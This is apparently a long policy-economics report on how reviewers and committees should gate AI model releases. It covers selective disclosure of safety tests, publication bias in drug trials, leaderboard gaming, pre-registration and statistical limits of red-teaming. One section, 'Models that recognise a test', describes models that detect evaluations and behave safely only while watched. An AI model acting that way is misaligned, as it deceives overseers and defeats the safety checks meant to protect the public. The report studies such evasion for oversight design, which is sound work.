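When the signal was perfect, the students behaved much as the theory predicts. They bought it far less often in groups of seven than in groups of three, and the larger groups made slightly more mistakes. When the signal was unreliable, they hardly free-rode. At a price of 8 points, the theory predicts that investigation would collapse in the larger groups, but about half the members still bought the signal, and groups of 13 were right more often than groups of three.

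In groups of three, the students bought less information than they should have at the two lower prices, so they didn't simply like buying it. But at 25 points, more than a quarter of them bought a signal worth at most 20 points even to someone deciding alone. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that a mixture of random mistakes and dislike of risk fits the results well.

This weakens the argument that large committees investigate too little, at least when tests are unreliable, as tests of AI models often are. It may also help a single decider, because if she is known to test more than she should, her approval threshold is higher and the developer has to supply better evidence. But a student who bought a signal for 8 points gave up only eight cents and a few seconds, while an evaluator who spends months testing a model that her colleagues are also testing gives up much more. She may be quicker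 to notice that she could leave the testing to them.

A second experiment found too little investigation instead of too much. In *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions*, Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (2017) put students in Mexico City into committees of three or seven, which decided by majority or unanimity. Students could abstain. Each member earned 1,000 points if the committee decided correctly. Before voting, each student could buy a signal that was right two-thirds of the time, at a random price between 1 and 100 points. A student deciding alone should have bought the signal at any of these prices, because it would have been worth about 167 points to her.

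Members bought more information under majority rule than under unanimity, as the theory predicts. Committee size made no significant difference, although the theory predicts a large one. Overall, members bought less information than they should have, and many who had bought none voted anyway. The theory implies that under majority rule, uninformed members should abstain and leave the decision to colleagues who may know more. Elbittar and colleagues explain the members' behavior by supposing that some voters treat their hunches as evidence. They estimate that about 40% of voters did this in three of the four versions of the experiment. If the share were half, their model implies that a committee of seven would do little better than a coin toss.

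Confident but uninformed voters weaken a committee by cancelling out the votes of members who investigated. A single decider may also trust her hunch too much to test the model, and then nobody can outvote her. A developer that knows she won't test has less reason to supply good evidence. The most demanding reviewer should be a safer choice than one picked at random, because a high approval threshold comes from a willingness to keep testing.

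The voting rule may have a different effect when a group can gather evidence in steps and decide when to stop. *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* compares this method in the laboratory with fixing the amount of evidence in advance. People who had to fix the amount collected too much. Gathering evidence in steps left people better off, especially under unanimity, while groups that used majority rule made particularly hasty and inaccurate decisions. Reviewers at a real gate can often ask for more tests, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can, so these results may be a better guide to their behaviour than experiments in which each member gets one chance to buy a signal.

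None of these committees faced a lobbyist, so the experiments test the theory of free-riding but not Akkar's unused threat. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, by Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, comes closer to testing that threat, although it studied individuals and the experimenters supplied the free evidence. Participants guessed the colour of a jar in which 60 of the 100 balls matched it. They could see four balls for free and buy up to five more, each of which reduced their prize. Whether the free evidence crowded out buying depended on its timing. In Akkar's model, the free evidence always comes first.

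## Does a developer that wants approval distort the evidence?

A developer that wants approval can shape the evidence without lying. It can report everything truthfully but stop once the reviewer has heard enough to approve, or it can test in private and show only the results that help. Akkar's theorem allows for early stopping but assumes commitment, which rules out hidden results.

### Truthful evidence that stops early

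The less cautious reviewer with good access to the model has a break-even belief of 0.6 and a cost of testing *k* of 1.25. Her approval threshold is 0.93, and she blocks without testing below 0.27. Suppose half of all models are safe and she decides alone. The developer designs a test that leaves her belief at either 0.93 or zero. Out of every 100 models, she then approves all 50 safe ones and 3.6 unsafe ones.

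The developer could have exposed those 3.6 models for free, but it would have lost an approval for each one. The reviewer knows that one in 15 of the models she approves is unsafe.

If the developer gave her no evidence, she would run her own test, which would raise her belief to 0.93 about 35% of the time and otherwise lower it to 0.27. The table compares the outcomes, with payoffs in units of her loss from one false approval.

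| | She tests alone | Developer supplies evidence | Developer reveals everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models approved | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Unsafe models approved | 4.7% | 7.1% | 0% |
| Value of her decisions | 0.194 | 0.298 | 0.333 |
| Cost of her tests | 0.126 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected payoff | 0.068 | 0.298 | 0.333 |

The developer's evidence raises the reviewer's expected payoff from 0.07 to 0.30, even though she approves more unsafe models. A little over half of the gain comes from tests she no longer has to pay for, and the rest comes from approving safe models she would otherwise have blocked.

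Whether the developer's evidence benefits people outside the review depends on how sure they need to be that a model is safe. With that evidence, the reviewer approves about 18.6 more models in every 100, of which 1.2 are unsafe, so about 93% of the additional releases are safe. That is enough for an outsider whose break-even belief is 0.9, but one whose break-even belief is 0.99 would prefer that the reviewer rely only on her own tests.

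Akkar compares voting rules assuming a lobbyist is always present, so his theorem does not cover how a committee that faces a lobbyist differs from one that doesn't. In his model, free evidence cannot make a single decider worse off on average if it is honest, because she could always ignore it, but this is separate from the theorem.

### Running the test until it passes

Without commitment, the developer can try again after a failed test. Suppose it privately runs five independent versions of the test from the first section, which passes 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and shows the reviewer only the best result. An unsafe model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the developer can show a pass for 67% of unsafe models. A reviewer who thinks the test was run only once raises her belief that the model is safe from 0.5 to 0.8, when she should raise it only to 0.6.

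The pass is real, and running five tests was a good idea. If the developer had published all five results, the reviewer could have approved every model that passed at least three. She would have approved 94% of safe models and 6% of unsafe ones, far better than she could do with a single test.

| Versions run in private | Safe models with a pass to show | Unsafe models with a pass to show | Correct belief after a pass |
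|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 0.73 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 0.60 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% | 0.53 |
| 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.50 |

A reviewer who knows how many versions the developer ran can avoid being fooled by using the last column. She can't recover the lost information, though, and after 50 runs she learns nothing from a pass.

Her suspicion also hurts the developer. If her break-even belief is 0.8 and she can't test for herself, a single honest run would win approval for half of all models. Once she knows that the developer runs even two versions and shows the better one, she blocks every model. The developer would therefore like to commit to a single honest run, if it could make that commitment believable.

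### When can reviewers work out what is missing?

A reviewer can sometimes infer a result that a developer hides. Suppose a developer has one safety score between 0 and 100, and the reviewer knows that the score exists. A developer with 100 will publish it. The reviewer will then infer that a silent developer scored below 100, so a developer with 99 will publish too, and the same logic continues down the scale until only the worst score stays hidden. Economists call this the unraveling principle. It holds only if the reviewer knows that the result exists and the developer can show everything it has.

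*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which each sender learned the true state, saw a pool of signals about it, and chose which to show a receiver, who had to guess the state. The sender always wanted a high guess. She could hide signals but not invent them. She could show at most one signal in some sessions and at most three in others, and the pool held either no more signals than she could show, or 10, or 50.

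As the pool grew, senders showed more flattering signals and receivers trusted them less, as the theory predicts. But receivers did not discount the signals enough, and their guesses were too high in every version of the experiment. Their mistakes about selected signals and about missing ones were similar in size, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

When the true state was bad, a minority of senders held back flattering signals that would have misled the receiver, although the theory predicts they would send them. Some developers may have similar scruples, but a reviewer can't easily tell which. She also has a harder task than the participants, who knew the size of the pool.

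Uncertainty about the number of tests is central to *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026). In the model, the sender publicly commits to one test and publishes the result, but may then run more tests in secret and show only the results it likes. If the receiver knows that the sender can run exactly three more tests, the sender can prove it is hiding nothing by showing her three more results, even from uninformative tests. If she doesn't know the number, she can never be sure she has seen every result.

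This matters only if the sender could gain by showing more evidence, which it can't at a gate with two options. The committed test leaves the reviewer's belief either at *q*, where she already approves, or at zero, where no truthful evidence can change her mind. Dai and colleagues give Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor as an example of such a case. They prove that in at least one equilibrium he does as well as under full commitment, however unsure the judge is about his secret investigations.

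This changes if the reviewer has a third option. Suppose she allows a limited release when her belief that the model is safe reaches one-third, and a general release when it reaches two-thirds. The test that the developer committed to leaves her belief at one-third, so she allows a limited release. The developer could then run a decisive test in secret and publish the result only if it proves that the model is safe. A reviewer who expects this will treat the lack of a published result as evidence that the model is unsafe, and may no longer allow even the limited release. If she is uncertain enough about how many secret tests the developer can run, no equilibrium is as good for the developer as commitment would be. Akkar's model has only two options, so its commitment assumption is less fragile than it would be at a gate that also offers staged releases.

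Extreme suspicion can even help the reviewer. When the sender could run any number of secret tests, Dai and colleagues find another equilibrium in which the receiver assumes the worst about anything the evidence leaves open, so the sender reveals everything at the start. A developer facing the same gate could therefore provide minimal evidence or disclose everything, depending on what it expects the reviewer to believe.

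### Testing with no public commitment at all

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) also removes the public test. The sender chooses and runs every test in private, and the receiver knows only the odds of each possible number of runs. In one version of the example, half of all products are good, and the receiver must be at least 75% sure a product is good to adopt it. The sender can do one run half the time, two runs a quarter of the time, three an eighth of the time, and so on.

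With AI models, the developer would choose a test that passes every safe model and 20% of unsafe ones, repeat it as often as it could, and show the reviewer a pass if it got one. Taken at face value, a pass would justify a belief of 0.83 that the model is safe. But the hidden repeats give the developer a pass to show for a third of unsafe models, and the reviewer, allowing for this, arrives at exactly 0.75. She approves two-thirds of all models, the same share as under commitment. Her suspicion forces the developer to use a stricter test, but the hidden repeats cancel out the extra strictness.

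The reviewer is not misled as long as she has the right odds for how many times the developer can run the test. If she were wrong and the developer could always manage five runs, 67% of unsafe models would pass at least once, and only 60% of the models she approved would be safe. Drug regulators have decades of experience with how many trials a company can afford. Automated tests of AI models are much cheaper to repeat, and a reviewer has little basis for estimating the number of runs.

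Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can match its commitment payoff under quite general conditions, including when the receiver has more than two options. This seems to conflict with Dai and colleagues because the two papers make different assumptions about how the receiver reacts to a disclosure she did not expect. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, she can draw any conclusion from it, and can even doubt conclusive proof that the state is good. Dai and colleagues require her to believe such proof. Their requirement seems more realistic for a safety reviewer, but the two papers agree anyway when the choice is between approving and blocking.

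Hidden testing can also produce better evidence than open testing. *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) studies a sender who designs tests one after another in private and reveals as many results as he likes. He persuades the receiver less often than he would if all his tests were public, and she gets better information. Her decisions improve as he has more to gain from persuading her.

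The result probably holds because the sender has to pay for these tests. A reviewer who knows the developer can keep testing will accept only evidence so strong that it would be too expensive to get by luck. The more the developer has to gain, the longer it would keep testing, and the stronger the evidence has to be. This protection is likely to be weak when another run costs almost nothing, as with many automated tests.

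### Choosing whom to persuade first

A developer can also choose who sees the evidence. In Caillaud and Tirole's *Consensus building* (2007), a sponsor needs a committee's approval and controls access to a detailed report that takes time and effort to study. The sponsor would like everyone to approve without reading it. If they won't, he gives it to a member whose support will sway the others.

Suppose two reviewers must both approve a release. One worries about cyberattacks and thinks there is a 40% chance that the release is acceptable on that count. The other worries about loss of human control and thinks there is a 25% chance that it is acceptable on that count. Each gains 1 from a release that is acceptable by her standard and loses 1 from a release that isn't. Studying the report lowers a reviewer's payoff by 0.3. The two dangers are related, so if the release is acceptable to the first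 reviewer, there is a 55% chance that it is also acceptable to the second.

If the second reviewer decided alone, she would block every release without opening the report, because reading it would gain her at most 0.25. The first reviewer expects to gain 0.4 from reading it, so she does. If the first reviewer approves, the second reviewer's belief rises to 55%, which leads her to approve too without reading the report. Adding the first reviewer's veto therefore gets the developer its release 40% of the time instead of never. Caillaud and Tirole prove that adding veto holders can help a sponsor in this way even when every member starts out reluctant.

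They also found that the sponsor may benefit from keeping each member unsure whether the others are already in favor. Akkar's developer would gain nothing from either tactic, because the reviewers understand its evidence without effort. Real safety reports can be long and technical, and a reviewer who is short of time may rely on a colleague the developer has briefed first. A single decider can make the same mistake if she approves because of someone else's endorsement.

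### What drug companies published

The best evidence of selective reporting comes from medicine, where researchers can compare what companies told regulators with what they published. A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the agency, but for a long time it could choose which to publish in journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with any matching publications.

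The review *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that the FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and that 37 of these were published. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that suggested success. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the published trials than in the FDA's data.

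In a follow-up with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. By then, journals had begun to require trial registration, and a 2007 law required companies to report results. The follow-up found that the share of negative trials that companies published accurately rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones, and that the exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by half. These figures are rough because there were only 15 negative trials of the newer drugs. The newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them harder to hide.

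One of the four drugs, vilazodone, had seven trials. Two succeeded and five failed, and only the two successes appeared in journals. The FDA knew about all seven and approved the drug anyway, so a reviewer who sees all the evidence may still say yes. But she knows that only two of the seven trials succeeded, while a doctor who relied on the journals would have counted two out of two.

### Private versions on an AI leaderboard

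AI companies have had similar opportunities. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that shows users answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

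To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. If that margin is the usual 95% interval, a company that entered 27 identical copies and published only the best score would gain about 20 points on average without improving the model.

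They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Part of the gain from choosing the higher-scoring version is real, and developers have good reasons to compare versions before a release. But readers of the leaderboard could not tell how much of a published score came from a better model and how much from luck.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper. The paper is evidence that large developers will test privately and publish selectively when the rules allow it. It is weaker evidence of what they do with safety tests, because the leaderboard measures which answers people like and a good score is not a condition of release.

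There is less direct evidence about safety reports. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic, METR agreed with one of the company's conclusions but found the evidence for it weak, so a weak report doesn't prove that the model is dangerous or that the developer hid anything. Anthropic did interpret missing survey answers as reassuring, which is relevant to disclosure because a sceptical reviewer would treat a missing test result as a bad sign.

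### Models that recognise a test

Even if an honest developer publishes every test run, the results can mislead everyone, including the developer. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may behave well during the tests and differently afterwards.

Repeating the test doesn't help, because every run contains the same error. Suppose half of all models are safe, and 30% of the unsafe ones recognise the test and behave exactly as a safe model would. Those models look safe however many results the developer publishes. Even a perfect record can raise the reviewer's probability that a model is safe only to 1/1.3, or about 0.77, so a reviewer who requires 0.8 can never approve a model on this evidence.

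A reviewer should decide what to ask for based on the cause she suspects. She should ask for the missing runs if she suspects hidden results. If she suspects that the model recognises the test, she needs other evidence, such as tests that are harder to tell from real work, or records of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Both problems occur when a developer finds signs in its own records that the model recognised the test and leaves them out of its report.

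### Registering tests in advance

To restore commitment, the developer must fix its test before it knows the result and be unable to hide the result afterwards. Registration addresses the first requirement. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (2022) models an analyst who can send the decision-maker a plan before seeing the data, and who can later leave out statistics but can't lie about them. With a plan, the decision-maker knows which results to expect, so she can count a missing one against the analyst.

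The antidepressant trials suggest that registration works, though imperfectly. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues list registry numbers for eight of the 15 negative trials of newer drugs. All eight were published, although two of the published versions conflicted with the FDA's reading. Of the seven trials without a listed number, only one was published. But five of the six unpublished trials were of vilazodone, so the pattern may be due as much to that drug's makers as to registration.

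A duty to publish also needs enforcement. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that companies and other sponsors reported only 40.9% of the trials due in 2018 and 2019 within the one-year legal limit. A deployment gate has an advantage here because the reviewer can withhold approval until every registered result arrives, which gives a developer that wants to release its model a strong reason to deliver them all.

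Registration is easier to get around with AI models than with drugs. A drug company can't secretly run a 500-patient trial before registering it, but a developer can try five tests overnight and register the one its model passed. If the official run uses new questions and the earlier pass was luck, an unsafe model's chance of passing falls back to 20%. If the official run repeats the same questions and the model gives the same answers, the chance stays at 67%.

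A developer that knows the test can also train for it. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on data from Chatbot Arena raised a model's win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. So the developer should register the purpose and scoring of a test, and someone else should keep the questions secret until the official run.

### Publishing every run

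Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. A rule like this would turn the five-run developer's misleading evidence into very good evidence. But it has to cover all the results. Farina and colleagues point out that requiring senders to disclose a fixed number of signals achieves little when they have many more to choose from, because they already fill the quota with their best ones.

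A weaker rule would let the developer stop reporting whenever it liked. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) studies a sender who can reveal a result only if he also reveals all the earlier ones. He can't show a lucky pass without the failures that preceded it, but he can still hide any results after the last one he shows. A reviewer would need a record of all the runs, kept by someone other than the developer.

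She also has to understand what each test measures. *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification* (Felgenhauer, 2017) models a receiver who must spend effort to check how a test was designed. Even if the sender has to reveal every result, communication breaks down when he can design the test freely. If the reviewer never checked the design, the developer could publish all the results of a test that no model could fail.

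California's frontier AI law, SB 53, shows how hard it can be to check companies' claims. It follows the approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Companies write and disclose their own safety practices, and the law holds them to their promises. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the AI policy group ARI, the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more favourable and stresses that the law empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. But it concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

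In some models, full disclosure can leave the decision-maker worse off. Felgenhauer and Loerke's receiver gets better information when testing is private, because a sender who tests in public can stop at the minimum evidence needed to persuade the receiver. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied an agent who tests a product's safety for a more cautious decision-maker, and found cases where both do better when the testing is hidden. Her agent would agree with the decision-maker if both knew the facts. A company's own safety team may fit that description, but a developer that wants approval whatever the facts does not.

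Of these remedies, registration with compulsory publication comes closest to restoring the commitment that Akkar assumes. If the reviewer can only approve or block, one registered test whose result must be published may be enough, because Dai and colleagues' result implies that extra secret tests need not matter. If she can also allow a limited release, the developer has to account for every run. Either way, she gets evidence that is truthful but minimal, as in Akkar's model.

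### Letting the reviewer choose the test

A reviewer can gain more from choosing the test than from commitment. If tests were free, as they are for Akkar's developer, she would order one that revealed whether the model was safe. The reviewer in the first example would then block all the unsafe models and raise her payoff from 0.30 to 0.33. Any other reviewer would order the same test and agree with her about the result, so the voting rule would no longer matter. Akkar's theorem is useful because developers usually control which tests they run.

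A test the developer has never seen is also harder to rehearse or train for, and the model may be less likely to recognise it. But the reviewer can order only the tests she thinks of, and the developer usually knows more about where its model is weak. She should choose some tests herself and require the developer to register the rest.

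## What happens when safety evidence is costly or inconclusive?

A developer that registers its tests and publishes every result may still be unable to show that a safe model is safe. Akkar's theorem rules this out by assuming that the developer can run any test for free. Without that assumption, a committee has to weigh the safe models that a strict decider blocks against the unsafe releases she prevents.

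### When the developer has only a few tests

Akkar relaxes his assumption by giving the developer a fixed list of tests. In Proposition 3, he proves that the theorem still holds if the list includes the test designed for the most demanding reviewer, which leaves her belief that the model is safe at either zero or her approval threshold. Without that test, the theorem is not guaranteed to hold, but it may still do so, for example if the only test on the list shows conclusively whether the model is safe, since everyone then makes the same decisions.

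His counterexample has two reviewers who start with a belief of 0.5 that the model is safe. The strict reviewer needs a belief of at least 0.8 to approve it, and the lenient one needs at least 0.6. These approval thresholds equal their break-even beliefs because investigating is too burdensome for either reviewer ever to do it. The developer has two tests. One is right 80% of the time, and moves the reviewers' belief to 0.8 if the model passes or 0.2 if it fails. The other passes every safe model and two-thirds of unsafe ones, so a pass moves their belief to 0.6 and a fail moves it to zero.

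If the strict reviewer decides, the developer has to use the 80% test, because a pass on the other test never raises her confidence that the model is safe above 0.6. The lenient reviewer would accept a pass on either test, so the developer gives her the other one, which passes 83 models in 100, while the 80% test passes 50.

| | Strict reviewer decides | Lenient reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after the developer's test | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0 or 0.6 |
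| Safe models approved | 80% | 100% |
| Unsafe models approved | 20% | 67% |

Neither arrangement is better on both counts. The missing test would have passed every safe model and only a quarter of the unsafe ones, leaving the strict reviewer's belief that the model is safe at either zero or 0.8.

We can extend Akkar's comparison by weighing the two kinds of mistake. Replacing the strict decider with the lenient one releases 10 more safe models in every 100 and 23.3 more unsafe ones. That is an improvement only if the gain from approving a safe model is more than 2.33 times the loss from approving an unsafe one, that is, if the break-even belief is below 0.3.

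Both reviewers are far from that point. The lenient one gains two-thirds as much from a safe release as she loses from an unsafe one, so she too should want the strict reviewer to decide. Over 100 models, the strict reviewer's decisions give her a net benefit of 16.7 times her loss from one false approval, while her own give her none because the developer provides only enough evidence for her to break even. The counterexample therefore shows that the theorem's advice can fail for someone, but the members of this committee would still follow it.

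The two reviewers would disagree if no test could satisfy the strict one. Suppose the developer's only test leaves them believing that a model is safe with probability zero or 0.7. The strict reviewer blocks all 100 models. The lenient reviewer approves all 50 safe models and 21.4 unsafe ones, and these approvals are worth 11.9 to her and −8.9 to the strict reviewer.

The gain from a safe release might be more than 2.33 times the loss from an unsafe one if the model is useful and its worst fault is an occasional bad answer, but it cannot be if the model might cause a catastrophe. For someone who thinks an unsafe release is 99 times as bad as a safe release is good, the ratio of gain to loss is about 0.01. She prefers the strict decider to the lenient one, but she would rather block every release than have either, because one in five of the models that pass the 80% test is unsafe. So when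 the feared loss is catastrophic and the evidence is weak, nothing should be released until someone develops a better test, and the public does without the safe models in the meantime.

### How many trials would it take?

Some dangerous failures may be very rare. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 299,572 trials without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial produced a failure, the developer would need about 474,000 trials in total to support the same claim. Even a perfect run would not show that the model never fails, because a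 model that fails once in a million uses would get through 300,000 trials without a failure 74% of the time.

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a clean run on it rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 700. Kaur doesn't conclude that such suites are useless, since 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a rate above 1 in 100, and seven of the eight suites have nearly that many prompts or more.

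If safe models never fail, a long run of trials works like the test Akkar's developer designs for a single decider. One failure proves that the model is unsafe, and the longer the run continues without one, the more confident the reviewer becomes that the model is safe. In the table, half of all models are safe and the rest fail on average once in 100,000 uses.

| Trials without a failure | Unsafe models that pass | Belief after a clean run |
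|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 98% | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.73 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 460,000 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 690,000 | 0.1% | 0.999 |

A developer that can run only 100,000 trials cannot satisfy a reviewer whose threshold is 0.8, so the guarantee in Proposition 3 no longer holds for a committee that puts her in charge. Raising a reviewer's threshold adds fewer trials than ruling out a rarer failure, though. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes 50% more trials, while ruling out a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

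The assumption that safe models never fail is optimistic. Kaur instead compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that fails half as often. About 78% of acceptable models would then fail at least once in 300,000 trials, and a clean run would raise the reviewer's probability that the model is acceptable only to 0.82. For a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's formula requires 921,028 clean trials. Only about 1% of acceptable models would pass them all.

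A better test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Suppose a team of expert attackers can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, a reviewer who initially gave it a 0.5 probability of being safe should raise that to 0.9. Kaur estimates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and the same formula gives about 440,000 for 1 in 100,000. But the developer has to know how often the attackers succeed, so it must try them on a model it knows to be dangerous. Attackers who can break every model, safe or unsafe, provide no evidence about whether a particular model is safe.

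### Are the trials independent?

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, so one result doesn't help predict the next. But developers often write test prompts by varying a few templates, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) notes that near-duplicate prompts add little information and lead to overconfidence in the results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, a standard correction that Kaur uses makes 300,000 prompts worth about 88,000 independent ones. To get as much information as 300,000 independent prompts would provide, the developer would need roughly a million.

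Repeating a prompt doesn't produce independent trials either. In one safety test of Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, for a total of 1,640 responses. One of the prompts that caused trouble did so in about half of its responses. An expert who tries 100 attacks, basing each on how the last one went, has also run only one trial in Kaur's sense.

Adding more prompts doesn't help if the model detects that it is being tested, or if the test leaves out the situations that cause the failure. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Real attackers' prompts may resemble the test prompts more closely, but no large public collection of them exists to check this.

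The developer also has to decide when to stop testing. If it checks results as they arrive and stops once they look good enough, an ordinary 95% bound is no longer reliable. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs a bound that remains valid whenever the developer stops. It limits the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before, since the developer can fix or plan for the kinds it already knows. On records of real coding sessions, this bound was tighter than those from simpler methods.

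This is a sensible stopping rule, but its basic form requires independent tasks drawn from the way people will use the model. Li and colleagues can adjust for tasks drawn from a different mix, but not for situations the test could never include. The bound also covers only how often a new failure will appear, not how much damage it will do.

### A developer that can give up

A developer that pays for its own tests can stop when the results look bad. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this using the example of drug companies. The developer pays for research a little at a time and everyone sees the results, so the shared belief that the product is safe rises or falls as evidence comes in. The reviewer approves the product once that belief reaches her threshold, and the developer gives up once it falls too low for the chance of approval to justify the cost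 of continuing.

Henry and Ottaviani prove that a higher threshold makes the developer give up sooner. The table gives an example calculated from their model, ignoring the cost of delay. It assumes that half of all AI models are safe, and that research is expensive enough that a developer facing a threshold of 0.8 gives up when the belief that its model is safe falls to 0.1.

| Approval threshold | Belief at which the developer gives up | Safe models blocked | Unsafe models approved |
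|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 9% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 18% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.35 | 54% | 0.05% |

If research were free, no safe model would fail at any of these thresholds. Because research is costly here, more than half of safe models fail under the strictest reviewer, and the developer wouldn't start testing if the threshold were above about 0.9998.

So a committee can choose someone too demanding. In this example, a reviewer with a break-even belief of 0.8 would do best with a threshold of about 0.98. The right threshold depends on the stakes. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 blocks about 13 more safe models in every 100 and prevents about a third of one unsafe release. That is worthwhile for someone who thinks an unsafe release is at least 38 times as bad as a safe release is good. Anyone who fears a catastrophe probably thinks this.

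The reviewer also has to announce her threshold in advance and keep to it. Once the belief reaches 0.98, she will still want more evidence, because the developer pays for it. A developer that expects her to keep asking has less reason to start testing. Henry and Ottaviani show that both sides do better when she can commit to a lower threshold than she would apply case by case. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can keep requesting tests, could discourage testing if it didn't make clear when its requests would stop.

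They also find that when research is costly enough, total welfare is higher if the developer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it application, which the reviewer approves as soon as she breaks even. But total welfare here is the developer's gain from approval plus the reviewer's payoff, so harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it lowers the reviewer's payoff. The result is therefore a weak argument for easy approval of a product that could hurt millions of people who took no part in the review.

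### Releases that a regulator can undo

Approval is final in that model. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) adds a second phase after release, when people keep learning about the product. A planner who cared about everyone would use three thresholds: one for abandoning the product before release, a higher one for releasing it, and one in between for withdrawing it later. Learning after release has no direct cost, but the public bears any harm the product causes in the meantime.

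The option to withdraw a model can make an earlier release reasonable. Suppose a reviewer's break-even belief is 0.95, so an unsafe release is 19 times as bad to her as a safe one is good. Suppose also that an unsafe model would do its harm evenly over a year, but a regulator would notice and withdraw it after a month. She then stands to lose only a twelfth as much, and her break-even belief falls to 0.61. If half the harm came on the first day, her break-even belief would fall only to 0.91, and if all of it came then, withdrawal would make no difference.

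Henry and colleagues find that the best rules depend on how much of a safe product's benefit goes to the company. If most of the benefit goes to other people, the company has too little reason to test, so the regulator should be lenient about both release and withdrawal. If the company keeps most of the benefit, it tends to persist too long with products that look bad. The regulator should then hold to the ideal thresholds and make the company pay for harm.

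Their main model assumes that harm builds up over time. They note that if the harm instead arrives as a single event, the prospect of paying for it no longer gives the company a reason to withdraw the product, because the damage is already done. The regulator then has to force the withdrawal, which at best prevents a second event.

Withdrawing a model can also be expensive or impossible. Businesses may have built products on it, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study decisions that are costly to reverse and work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen them.

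### Starting with a limited release

A reviewer who isn't ready to approve a model for everyone may still be willing to let a few people use it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release the model publicly or withdraw it. In their analysis, this rule achieves the best outcome for society, but a tax on expected harm does not, partly because the regulator can't observe how risky developers think their models are.

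Suppose a reviewer has a break-even belief of 0.8 and thinks a model is 75% likely to be safe. If she can only block the model or release it to everyone, she blocks it, because a general release would be worth −0.0625 to her. Suppose instead that she can first release it to 2% of customers, with 2% of the benefit and 2% of the harm. This trial exposes half of all unsafe models and never flags a safe one. Running it lowers her expected payoff by about 0.001, but the option to release the model widely if nothing goes wrong is worth about 0.061. She should therefore allow the trial, even though she still thinks the model is only 75% likely to be safe.

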